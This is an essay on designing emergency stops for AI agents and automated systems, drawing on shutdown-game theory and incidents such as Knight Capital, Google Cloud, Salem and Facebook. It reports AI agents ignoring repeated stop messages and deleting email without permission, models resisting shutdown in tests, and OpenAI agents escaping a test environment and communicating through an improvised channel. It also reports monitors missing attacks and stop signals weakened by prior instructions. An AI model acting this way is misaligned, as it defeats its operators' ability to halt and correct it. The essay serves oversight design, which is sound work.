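A cruder rule, that a stopped machine stays stopped until a person resets it, might have kept the Cruise car from moving again after the crash. The car had already braked to a stop, so pulling over amounted to a restart that nobody had authorised. Under this rule, the car would have stayed in place after any impact it could not identify until someone had looked underneath. The rule would also sometimes block a road for no good reason. Cruise's recall changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind.

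### The off-switch game

A car that can choose where to stop could, in principle, also choose not to stop. Researchers have therefore asked what would give a capable system a reason to let people switch it off. The basic worry is that almost any task gives the system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

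Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0, because the human vetoes it | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

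Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, even though the robot was already fairly confident. The robot learns from the human's decision, so the off switch helps it achieve its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

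The human has to be right often enough, though. If the human makes the correct choice with probability q in either case, then:

value of waiting = 0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4

Waiting is worth more than 4 only when q is more than two-thirds. If the human decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the human must be. If the robot estimates a 99 percent chance that the action is good, the human must be right about 98 percent of the time before waiting is the better choice. A robot that is completely certain has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

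People most need to stop a system when it is confidently wrong, as the Cruise car's software was about the impact, but in this model such a system has the least incentive to let them.

The game also leaves out losses caused by waiting. In the example, a loss of more than 4 from delay would outweigh the benefit. The human also decides before the robot acts, so using the off switch means rejecting a proposed action. Stopping a system halfway through an action is a harder choice, because it may leave a payment half-finished or a car across two lanes.

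*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a human and an AI each have information the other lacks, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often, even if both follow the best joint strategy. For example, an AI with a better sensor might stop asking the human about cases that are now clear, or start asking about doubtful cases that it previously could not tell apart from the rest.

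### Agents that would rather keep going

A system that learns from experience may also learn to avoid being stopped. If a warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers, and a supervisor keeps stopping it near a staircase, the robot may learn to avoid the supervisor as well as the stairs. In their 2016 work on safe interruption, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong look for ways to keep interruptions from changing what the robot learns to do. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this work as a way to build learning agents that do not resist when people modify their actions, including by shutting them down.

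An agent that can plan might foresee a shutdown without ever having experienced one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets out what people would want from such an agent: it shuts down when somebody presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise it pursues its goals competently. Thornley then proves three theorems about how hard this combination is to achieve. In rough form, and under technical conditions on how the agent forms its preferences:

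- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will pay a price now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The qualities that make an agent useful also give it a preference about whether it is stopped. A purchasing agent that can tell a good contract from a slightly better one will rarely be indifferent between finishing a negotiation and being switched off in the middle.

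Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish staying on from staying on against an explicit instruction. Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it shows agents would ignore an urgent request to avert a catastrophe. Showing that would require further assumptions about how little they care about human preferences.

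The reply works best when the stakes are enormous. Someone who tells a payroll agent to stop may just have noticed an odd account number. Nothing about that request suggests a disaster, and an agent with good evidence that the account is correct might reasonably conclude that the person is mistaken. In ordinary emergencies like this, the owner needs the agent to stop even if it disagrees.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have done this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where some moves make the game last longer. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance. If the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 9, an agent that chooses evenly between the two lengths averages 5, while an ordinary agent collects 9. The loss grows without limit as the long run's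 reward increases. However, it arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs, and an owner might accept some lost output to remove the agent's incentive to extend its own run.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) explores making shutdown an AI's main goal. The AI would work inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. A weak AI could not reach the switch, so it would pursue its secondary goal of being helpful. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would break out of the inner enclosure and shut itself down by pressing the switch, which would work like a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

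Conitzer has serious doubts about this scheme. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other systems to make sure that it stays off. It might also delay, to finish the secondary task or to improve its chances. If a profitable AI keeps switching itself off, its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure until it stops doing so, which removes the safeguard. A society that depended on such a system could also lose it without warning once the system worked out how to reach the switch.

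### Asking real agents to stop

These models assume agents with well-defined preferences, but agents built on language models fail in more ordinary ways. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshots, in which Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing deletion commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer running it. It stopped only when Yue killed every process there, according to a message quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

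Yue explained that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of the conversation to make room, and that the agent lost the original instruction in the process. That accounts for the first deletion, but not for the three ignored messages.

Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, according to its release notes, which do not mention Yue (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, so someone who panics and adds an explanation may not trigger the stop. But ordinary code can recognise a fixed phrase without relying on the model to interpret it.

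*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current models have also resisted shutdown in tests, even after confirming that the request was genuine. But an agent that stops whenever a message tells it to will also stop for an impostor. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. These figures are rough, with only 32 runs per model, but the differences are large. An agent that halts on request therefore needs a reliable way to verify who is asking, such as a digital signature.

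Outsiders sometimes need to stop an agent they do not control. A website's owner, for instance, may find somebody else's agent harvesting personal details from the site. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure whether a signal placed in a web page can halt such an agent. They gave agents 550 harmful tasks of eight kinds, on seven test websites, and tried four signals. They placed the signal on the second page of every run, so that every agent that had not already refused the task would receive it. A run counted as a success only if the agent halted immediately, before doing anything harmful.

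Among runs that reached the signal, the average halt rate across all four signals ranged from 8.9 percent for Gemma4 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2. The averages include one signal that hardly worked on any model. The best combination of signal, model and setup reached 98 percent. But someone who expects such a signal can weaken it by instructing the agent beforehand to ignore stop signals in web pages. That instruction reduced one signal's halt rate on Grok-4.3 from 71 to 31 percent of all runs.

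The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 normally completed 78.66 percent of 250 harmless tasks. With the three effective signals, this fell to 22 percent, 1.6 percent and 0.8 percent. The signal that barely halted malicious agents still cut completion to 48.39 percent. Lee and colleagues tested harmless tasks on only this model, so other models may behave differently, and they ran each combination once. Halt rates would probably be lower in real use than in the benchmark, since an agent might never open the page that carries the signal.

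A signal of this kind might be worth having on a page where almost any automated visitor is unwelcome, such as a page that exports a whole customer list. But even a 46 percent halt rate is far too low for the signal to be the only means of stopping a dangerous agent, because the agent would continue more than half the time.

### Ask first, then enforce

A system's own halt is often the best one available, but operators cannot count on it. A sensible design requests an orderly halt first, then enforces a separate stop if the system does not halt in time. Industrial machines do something similar in a category 1 stop. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers, signals a program to exit, waits 30 seconds by default and then kills it if it is still running.

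For an agent that makes payments, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The owner or an automatic trip orders the stop, and a fence at the bank connection immediately blocks new payments.
2. The agent receives a request to shut down in an orderly way. A clock on another computer starts at the same moment.
3. If the agent exits in time, a separate program checks that its process has ended and that its records match the bank's.
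4. If the deadline passes, the other computer ends the process, and the owner treats the agent's records as incomplete.

If the fence is in place before the grace period begins, the agent can't send any more payments during it, so waiting only adds delay. A vehicle has no equivalent, because it keeps moving while it looks for somewhere to stop. At 90 km/h, it travels 250 metres during a ten-second grace period.

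Where harm continues during the wait, the owner can estimate the longest grace period worth allowing:

longest wait = (chance of an orderly halt × cost that an orderly halt avoids) ÷ harm per second

If an abrupt stop would leave £600 of repair work, the agent halts properly 90 percent of the time, and the fault costs £10 a second, the limit on waiting for the agent to halt is 54 seconds. This assumes that the harm continues throughout the wait, so it favours stopping early. The 90 percent must be the agent's success rate during serious faults. If half of those faults also stop it from responding to requests, the limit falls to 30 seconds.

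The agent must not be able to extend the deadline. An agent that reports it is nearly finished may be right, but a faulty one can send the same report indefinitely. The enforced stop must also be tolerable in the conditions where it will be used. A deadline would not have helped at Chernobyl if it had triggered the insertion of the same control rods, which initially increased reactivity. For a car that has just hit something, the enforced stop should probably be to stay put with the brakes on.

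If a thief has taken over the agent, or somebody has deliberately set it to do harm, the owner should skip the request, use the separate stop at once, and accept the repair work. Asking the agent to stop would warn it and give it a few more seconds to act.

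## The case for prevention, and whether a stop can come in time

An automated system can do all its damage within seconds. The agent that erased PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to reach a stop. Sceptics of emergency stops would rather prevent harmful actions through narrow permissions, a person's approval before anything irreversible, and limits on how fast the system can act and how much it can spend.

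In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) apply this scepticism to the European Union's AI Act. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Agents also act faster than people can follow, especially when several of them interact. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore find the Act's provision for a stop button naive, because it assumes that overseers can understand an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting it is technically feasible.

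The objection that events must be specified in advance applies much less to people than to automatic trips, because people can press a stop for a reason nobody wrote down. Even a trip can respond to a result, such as £5,000 leaving an account within a minute, when nobody predicted the cause. Preventive rules have the same weakness, because a list of permissions is also a set of guesses made beforehand. The objection about speed is harder to answer.

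Another objection is that a distributed system cannot be shut down from one place. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a security vendor, notes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security sells tools for monitoring agents, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet. Both articles concern bills in the US Congress that would require developers to be able to halt their most powerful models. But a company with one payment agent only has to close its own routes to the bank, and Rebholz recommends this kind of local control.

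Even a single agent may have handed work to other agents, though. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) points out that killing the parent agent does not recall its helpers. A fence at the bank would block the helpers' payments too, but not any emails they were sending through another service.

Sceptics also worry that confidence in a stop will excuse giving a system too much power. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with machine identities and credentials, argues in *AI agent kill switches expose a deeper NHI governance gap* that an agent has usually logged in and used its permissions before anyone tries to stop it. Some vendors do present the stop as a reason to deploy more. CrowdStrike now sells an AI Kill Switch, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, calls security "the accelerant and the safety net for technology adoption", according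 to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security vendor, agrees that being able to stop agents lets companies move faster, but thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

This could leave an owner worse off. Suppose an agent could make 240 wrong payments of up to £100 each before its owner halted it. The owner installs a better stop that halves the number to 120 and, feeling safer, raises the limit on each payment to £300. The largest possible loss rises from £24,000 to £36,000. That is a reason not to respond to a better stop by raising the limit, but at any given limit the owner would still lose more without the better stop.

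### Counting what gets through

Whether a stop comes in time is partly a matter of arithmetic:

harmful actions = rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + actions already queued

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until a person or monitor detects the problem. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the stop, and propagation time from the order until the stop takes effect. The queued actions are those that will still go through after that because nothing holds them back.

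Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions a minute and has 40 more in the queue. If the response takes 10 minutes, the total is 20 × 10 + 40 = 240 harmful actions. An automatic trip after 10 seconds, with a fence that also holds the queue, reduces the total to about 3.

The total doesn't depend on how the 10 minutes divide up, but the best remedy does. Suppose detection takes 6 minutes, the decision 3 and propagation 1:

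| Change made | Response time | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 240 |
| The switch works instantly | 9 minutes | 220 |
| A fence holds the queue | 10 minutes | 200 |
| Staff decide in 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 190 |
| Automatic trip and fence | 10 seconds | About 3 |

A perfect switch prevents only 20 actions here. Spending the whole budget on a faster button achieves very little if staff still need six minutes to notice a fault.

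However, a stop command can take longer to spread than it seems. The engineer Tian Pan traces a typical software switch in tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026). The operator's change reaches the control service in about 0.2 seconds and takes 1 to 3 seconds to copy to other regions. A cache may keep serving the old setting for 30 to 60 seconds, each copy of the program may check for changes only once a minute, and a web client can add another 30 to 60 seconds. Each delay is a default that was sensible for some other purpose. If every delay is at its longest, the switch takes about three minutes, during which a system taking 20 actions a minute would take 61.

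Pan's remedy for fast harm is a switch inside the program that trips automatically when the number of actions, the error rate or the spending passes a limit. It can act within milliseconds to a few seconds. But it is also the kind of stop least separate from the program, so a fault in the program could disable it.

The formula assumes a steady rate, so it will underestimate the harm from an agent that launches copies of itself. It also assumes that somebody eventually notices the harm. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks over 10 trials. The monitoring caught only 8 of them in every trial and half of them in none. The test dates from the time of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and newer monitors may do better. But if nobody detects the harm, the response time has no upper limit, however fast the switch is.

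*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. It adds that they need not wait for a complete explanation, since a warning sign alone can trigger automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns. The formula has no separate term for understanding, but people who insist on understanding the problem first can add a great deal to the decision time, as happened at Knight Capital.

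### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account of its failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers.

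Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without end if it was activated.

Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. Releasing in stages gave no protection either, because the fault had no effect until the programme began and orders with the flag arrived.

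The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares.

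Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the applicable limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the positions were building up had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the flow of orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

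They looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and new customer orders now activated it there too.

By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

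Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do, since senior staff could see from the start that something was wrong. The SEC found that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm that disconnected within five minutes and investigated afterwards might have lost a tenth as much, though this is only a rough guide because losses on shares don't grow evenly.

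An automatic halt tied to that $2 million limit would probably have fired almost at once, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had none on the router that sent out the faulty orders.

Sceptics can fairly cite this case too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation, which would have taken a few minutes, could have averted the whole event. But prevention aimed at one cause tends to miss the next. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that particular fault but didn't consider more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from any source. A limit on total exposure would have covered mistakes nobody had anticipated.

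### Google's red button

When Google's cloud services failed on 12 June 2025, the faulty code already had a "red button" to switch it off. Google had added the code two weeks earlier to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to those services is authorised and within its quota. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so no stage of the release revealed the fault. When a policy change containing blank fields arrived, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds and Service Control crashed everywhere.

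Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's incident report. It gives these times from the start:

| Time elapsed | Progress |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were assessing the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and begun putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
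| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete and regions were starting to recover |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The last region had recovered |

A skilled team with the right switch responded quickly, and the response still took almost as long as Knight's. The engineers knew the cause after about 10 minutes, then spent about 15 minutes getting the button ready and another 15 rolling it out. The button worked, whereas Knight's improvised repair spread the fault. Recovery then caused another problem in some of the larger regions, where the restarting programs all hit the same database at once and overloaded it.

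Google usually uses a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, but this code had none. In benjamincongdon.me's *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (2025), the engineer Benjamin Congdon suggests that the team may have expected the button to work faster than it did, or thought that having it made a more gradual activation unnecessary. If he is right, this is a real example of a team accepting a risk because it had a stop.

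The evidence for that is thin, though, because Congdon had only the public report. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, warns that such reports list what engineers left out without explaining why their choices made sense at the time. Hochstein also asks how Google can be sure that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing, since the fault did not appear until two weeks after release.

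### OpenAI's thirty minutes

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company didn't learn of it for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even an instant stop switch could not have made up for that delay.

An earlier chance to act came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to agents communicating through a channel they had improvised. The staff on call judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Much as at Knight, staff had a warning, and the delay came from their decision.

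OpenAI has since changed both steps. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

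The change of default probably matters more than the deadlines. In June the staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule they need a reason to continue, and they have to pause if they are still unsure when the time runs out. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These targets allow an hour between the monitor's first alert and the pause. A payment agent taking 20 actions a minute could make 1,200 payments in that time, so the targets are far too slow for it. They are fast enough for an intrusion that develops over days. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to decide.

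That estimate deserves some caution because it is OpenAI's own, and in its retrospective review the company used lessons from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this sort of behaviour. An unfamiliar attack might go unnoticed for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI had similar monitors before the incident but wasn't running them on these evaluations, and that gap in coverage did more damage than any slowness. The company says it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the second half-hour.

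### What prevention adds, and what it lets through

When a person must approve an action before it happens, nobody has to react quickly to stop it, provided the reviewer catches the mistake. Stanford Law School contrasts this with checkpoints that interrupt an agent after a set time or number of requests. In a single run, an agent can search for information, fetch data and pass part of the job to another agent, so it may have made the important choices before it reaches a checkpoint.

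*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the same argument about an agent that writes software and may be secretly working against its operators. Shutting down the agent cannot prevent harm from code already in a product. The remedy is to deploy the agent's code only after it passes review, so that a slow review delays the code and doesn't extend the harm. If a problem is found later, the operators trace everything the agent has contributed since it was last known to be sound, remove those contributions from every build and check them again.

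Limits instead change the numbers in the formula. Suppose the bank connection in the earlier example passes only 5 payments a minute while the agent keeps producing 20. When the stop comes after 10 minutes, 50 payments have gone out and 190 are waiting. If the stop holds the queue, the limit has cut the harm from 240 payments to 50; otherwise all 240 still go out, only more slowly. A cap on the total is stronger. With payments of £100 and a cap of £2,000 a day, no more than 20 can go out each day, even if nobody intervenes.

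Security vendors also recommend preventive measures, though most have a commercial interest in doing so. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert tells IT Brew that companies should give each agent workload its own identity and restrict what it can reach. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular favours credentials that expire and a gateway that monitors agents' requests for sudden surges or repeated refusals. Ewing (2026), in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, wants fixed rules enforced when an action executes, because common guardrails only estimate whether the action is dangerous.

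A fixed rule can be perfectly reliable and still allow a mistake. The agent with the wrong bank details had permission to pay suppliers, and each payment might have been a normal size. Human approval could catch the error, but at 20 payments a minute a reviewer has three seconds for each one and will soon approve them unread. An owner can require approval only for new payees or large sums, but then nobody checks the small, routine payments for mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues concede that close oversight is costly and undermines the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone.

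Preventive controls also fail. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was meant to contain them, through flaws that nobody had known about. Google's outage began in Service Control, which is a preventive check. When it crashed, it blocked all requests, including legitimate ones. Google now plans to make it fail open, so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That may be right for a cloud service, but a payment agent whose spending check failed open could spend without limit during the fault. An owner who relies on prevention still needs a way to stop the agent when prevention fails.

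### Which harms leave time for a stop

The formula can be turned round to show how long an owner has:

longest response time = (harmful actions the owner can accept − actions already queued) ÷ rate

If the owner can accept 100 wrong payments, 40 are in the queue and the agent makes 20 a minute, people have 3 minutes to stop it. A fence that holds the queue extends this to 5 minutes. If the owner can accept only 30, the unfenced queue alone exceeds the limit and no response is fast enough. The owner then has to compare the time available with how long people actually take to notice and respond at night and during a holiday.

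| How the harm develops | Main protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly, and more slowly than people respond | A person with a stop | An agent sends five badly worded replies to customers an hour |
| Faster than people respond, but with a measurable sign | An automatic trip | A trading program sends out far more orders than it receives |
| The first action is already too much, or no sign appears in time | Prevention | An agent publishes a confidential document |

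A person can stop harm only if it is slow and visible. For slow faults that nobody notices, such as an agent corrupting records, regular checks by staff help more than a better stop button.

An automatic trip needs a measurable sign that something is wrong. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault whatever its cause. But payments to the wrong accounts may look exactly like correct ones until the bank starts rejecting them or suppliers complain. A trip set tightly enough to catch them early would also halt legitimate work.

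Only prevention can address harms such as deleting the only copy of a database, releasing a secret, or sending a single payment large enough to ruin the company. The owner should set the agent's permissions for these actions as if there were no emergency stop.

Most agents can cause more than one kind of harm. A payroll agent could empty the company's account with a single transfer, so the bank should refuse any payment above a set size without a person's approval. It could pay hundreds of people twice within a few minutes, so it also needs an automatic stop that compares the number of payments with the number of staff. It could also apply the wrong tax code to one new employee each week, and a payroll clerk who checks a sample every month would have time to find the error and stop it.

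## Whether a separate stop survives the failure it is meant for

Suppose the payroll agent takes its list of people to pay from the company's personnel database, and its automatic stop reads the number of staff from the same database. One night a faulty import enters all 400 employees twice. The agent makes 800 payments, and the stop allows them all because they match the staff count. Even if the stop has its own server, power supply and network connection, it fails because it relies on the same faulty data as the agent.

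This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two things that people expected to fail independently. The protection a separate stop gives depends largely on how often such faults occur.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a system needs an emergency stop with probability 1 in 100 each year, and the stop fails on 1 in 100 of those occasions. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of an emergency that nothing stops is:

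0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is about once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the emergencies have a cause that also disables the stop. In those cases the stop always fails, and in the other nine-tenths it fails 1 time in 100 as before:

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.01 × 0.109 = 0.00109

Unstopped emergencies now occur about once in 920 years, roughly eleven times as often. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of them, so making the stop itself more reliable achieves very little:

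| Arrangement | Yearly chance of an unstopped emergency | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| One stop, no shared causes | 0.01 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| One stop, a tenth of emergencies disable it | 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) | About 920 years |
| The same, with a stop ten times as reliable | 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) | About 990 years |
| The same, with two identical stops | 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) | About 1,000 years |
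| One stop, a hundredth of emergencies disable it | 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) | About 5,000 years |
| The original stop plus a different one that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.01 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1) | About 9,200 years |

No improvement that leaves the shared cause in place can raise the interval above 1,000 years. The last arrangement does much better because the shared cause doesn't affect its second stop, even though that stop is ten times less reliable than the first. Engineers call this diversity of design. They build the second protection from different parts, on a different principle or with different data, so that one fault is less likely to defeat both. For the payroll agent, the second stop could compare the number of payments that night with the number of accounts the bank paid last month.

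Diversity costs money, since the owner has to maintain two designs and keep people who understand both. It is also hard to know how much diversity is enough, because few owners see enough emergencies to measure the share that disable the stop. A company with 50 systems like the one above would have an emergency every two years on average, but an emergency that disabled the stop only about every 20 years. Few owners can wait that long for evidence, so they have to trace what the stop depends on and learn from other people's failures.

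### Salem, February 1983

On 25 February 1983, two redundant circuit breakers both failed to open at the Salem nuclear power plant in New Jersey. Operators were starting up the plant's first reactor when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system detected this and sent a signal to trip the reactor, or shut it down. Electricity reached the magnetic grips holding up the control rods through the two breakers in series, so opening either one would have dropped the rods. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later, and the rods fell.

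Each breaker had two attachments that could open it. One was a fail-safe design that opened the breaker when its voltage disappeared. The other, a shunt trip, needed power to work. The automatic signal went only to the fail-safe attachment, while the operators' switch worked both. The fail-safe attachments had stuck on both breakers, and investigators from the US regulator, the NRC, blamed poor maintenance, including poor lubrication. A fail-safe design protects against losing the signal, but it doesn't help when the mechanism that responds to the loss is stuck.

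A different trip mechanism therefore worked after duplicate ones had failed, but the manual trip was only partly separate from the automatic one. It used the same two breakers, and if those had jammed, the operators would have had to cut the power further upstream. Salem's automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed until after the second failure because operators had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

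The NRC then had similar plants connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. In 1984 it adopted a rule, section 50.62 of its regulations, for emergencies in which the normal trip system fails. Pressurised-water reactors, Salem's type, must have equipment that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system and independent of it from the sensor output onwards. Some other reactor designs must also have a second, diverse way of shutting down the reaction.

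The rule requires less than complete separation. The two systems may share sensors, and at Salem the rule required another way to limit the harm, by removing heat, but not a second way to insert the rods. Similarly, if a second way of halting the payment agent would depend on the same server, the software's owner could instead arrange for the bank to hold large payments overnight.

### Facebook, October 2021

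At Facebook, the shared part was the network. According to the company, engineers doing routine maintenance on 4 October 2021 ran a command to assess spare capacity on its backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

Facebook's name servers, which translate its site names into network addresses, were still running. Each server location was designed to withdraw from the internet if it could not reach the data centres, since that normally meant its own connection was bad and traffic should go elsewhere. This time every location lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody outside could find Facebook.

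Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network. The out-of-band network, which is meant for managing equipment when the normal one fails, was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also relied on the missing name servers. The company had to send people to the buildings, where security precautions slowed them and the routers were hard to modify even by hand. The outage lasted about six hours.

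This was a failure of recovery, not of an emergency stop, but a stop command sent over the same network would have had the same difficulty. A dead-man's switch doesn't need the network to deliver a command, because it stops the system when contact is lost. But Facebook's name servers followed a similar rule, and their withdrawal from the network when they lost contact extended the damage. Such a rule suits a payment agent, whose work can usually wait. It is riskier for a service that people need to make repairs, particularly if every copy can lose contact at once.

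### Stops built into agent frameworks

Companies usually build AI agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools. Most frameworks include controls for asking for a person's approval, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. These controls share the framework's scheduler, which decides what work runs when. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how well these controls work in six open-source frameworks.

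Khan first set out what an operator would reasonably expect, in four clauses:

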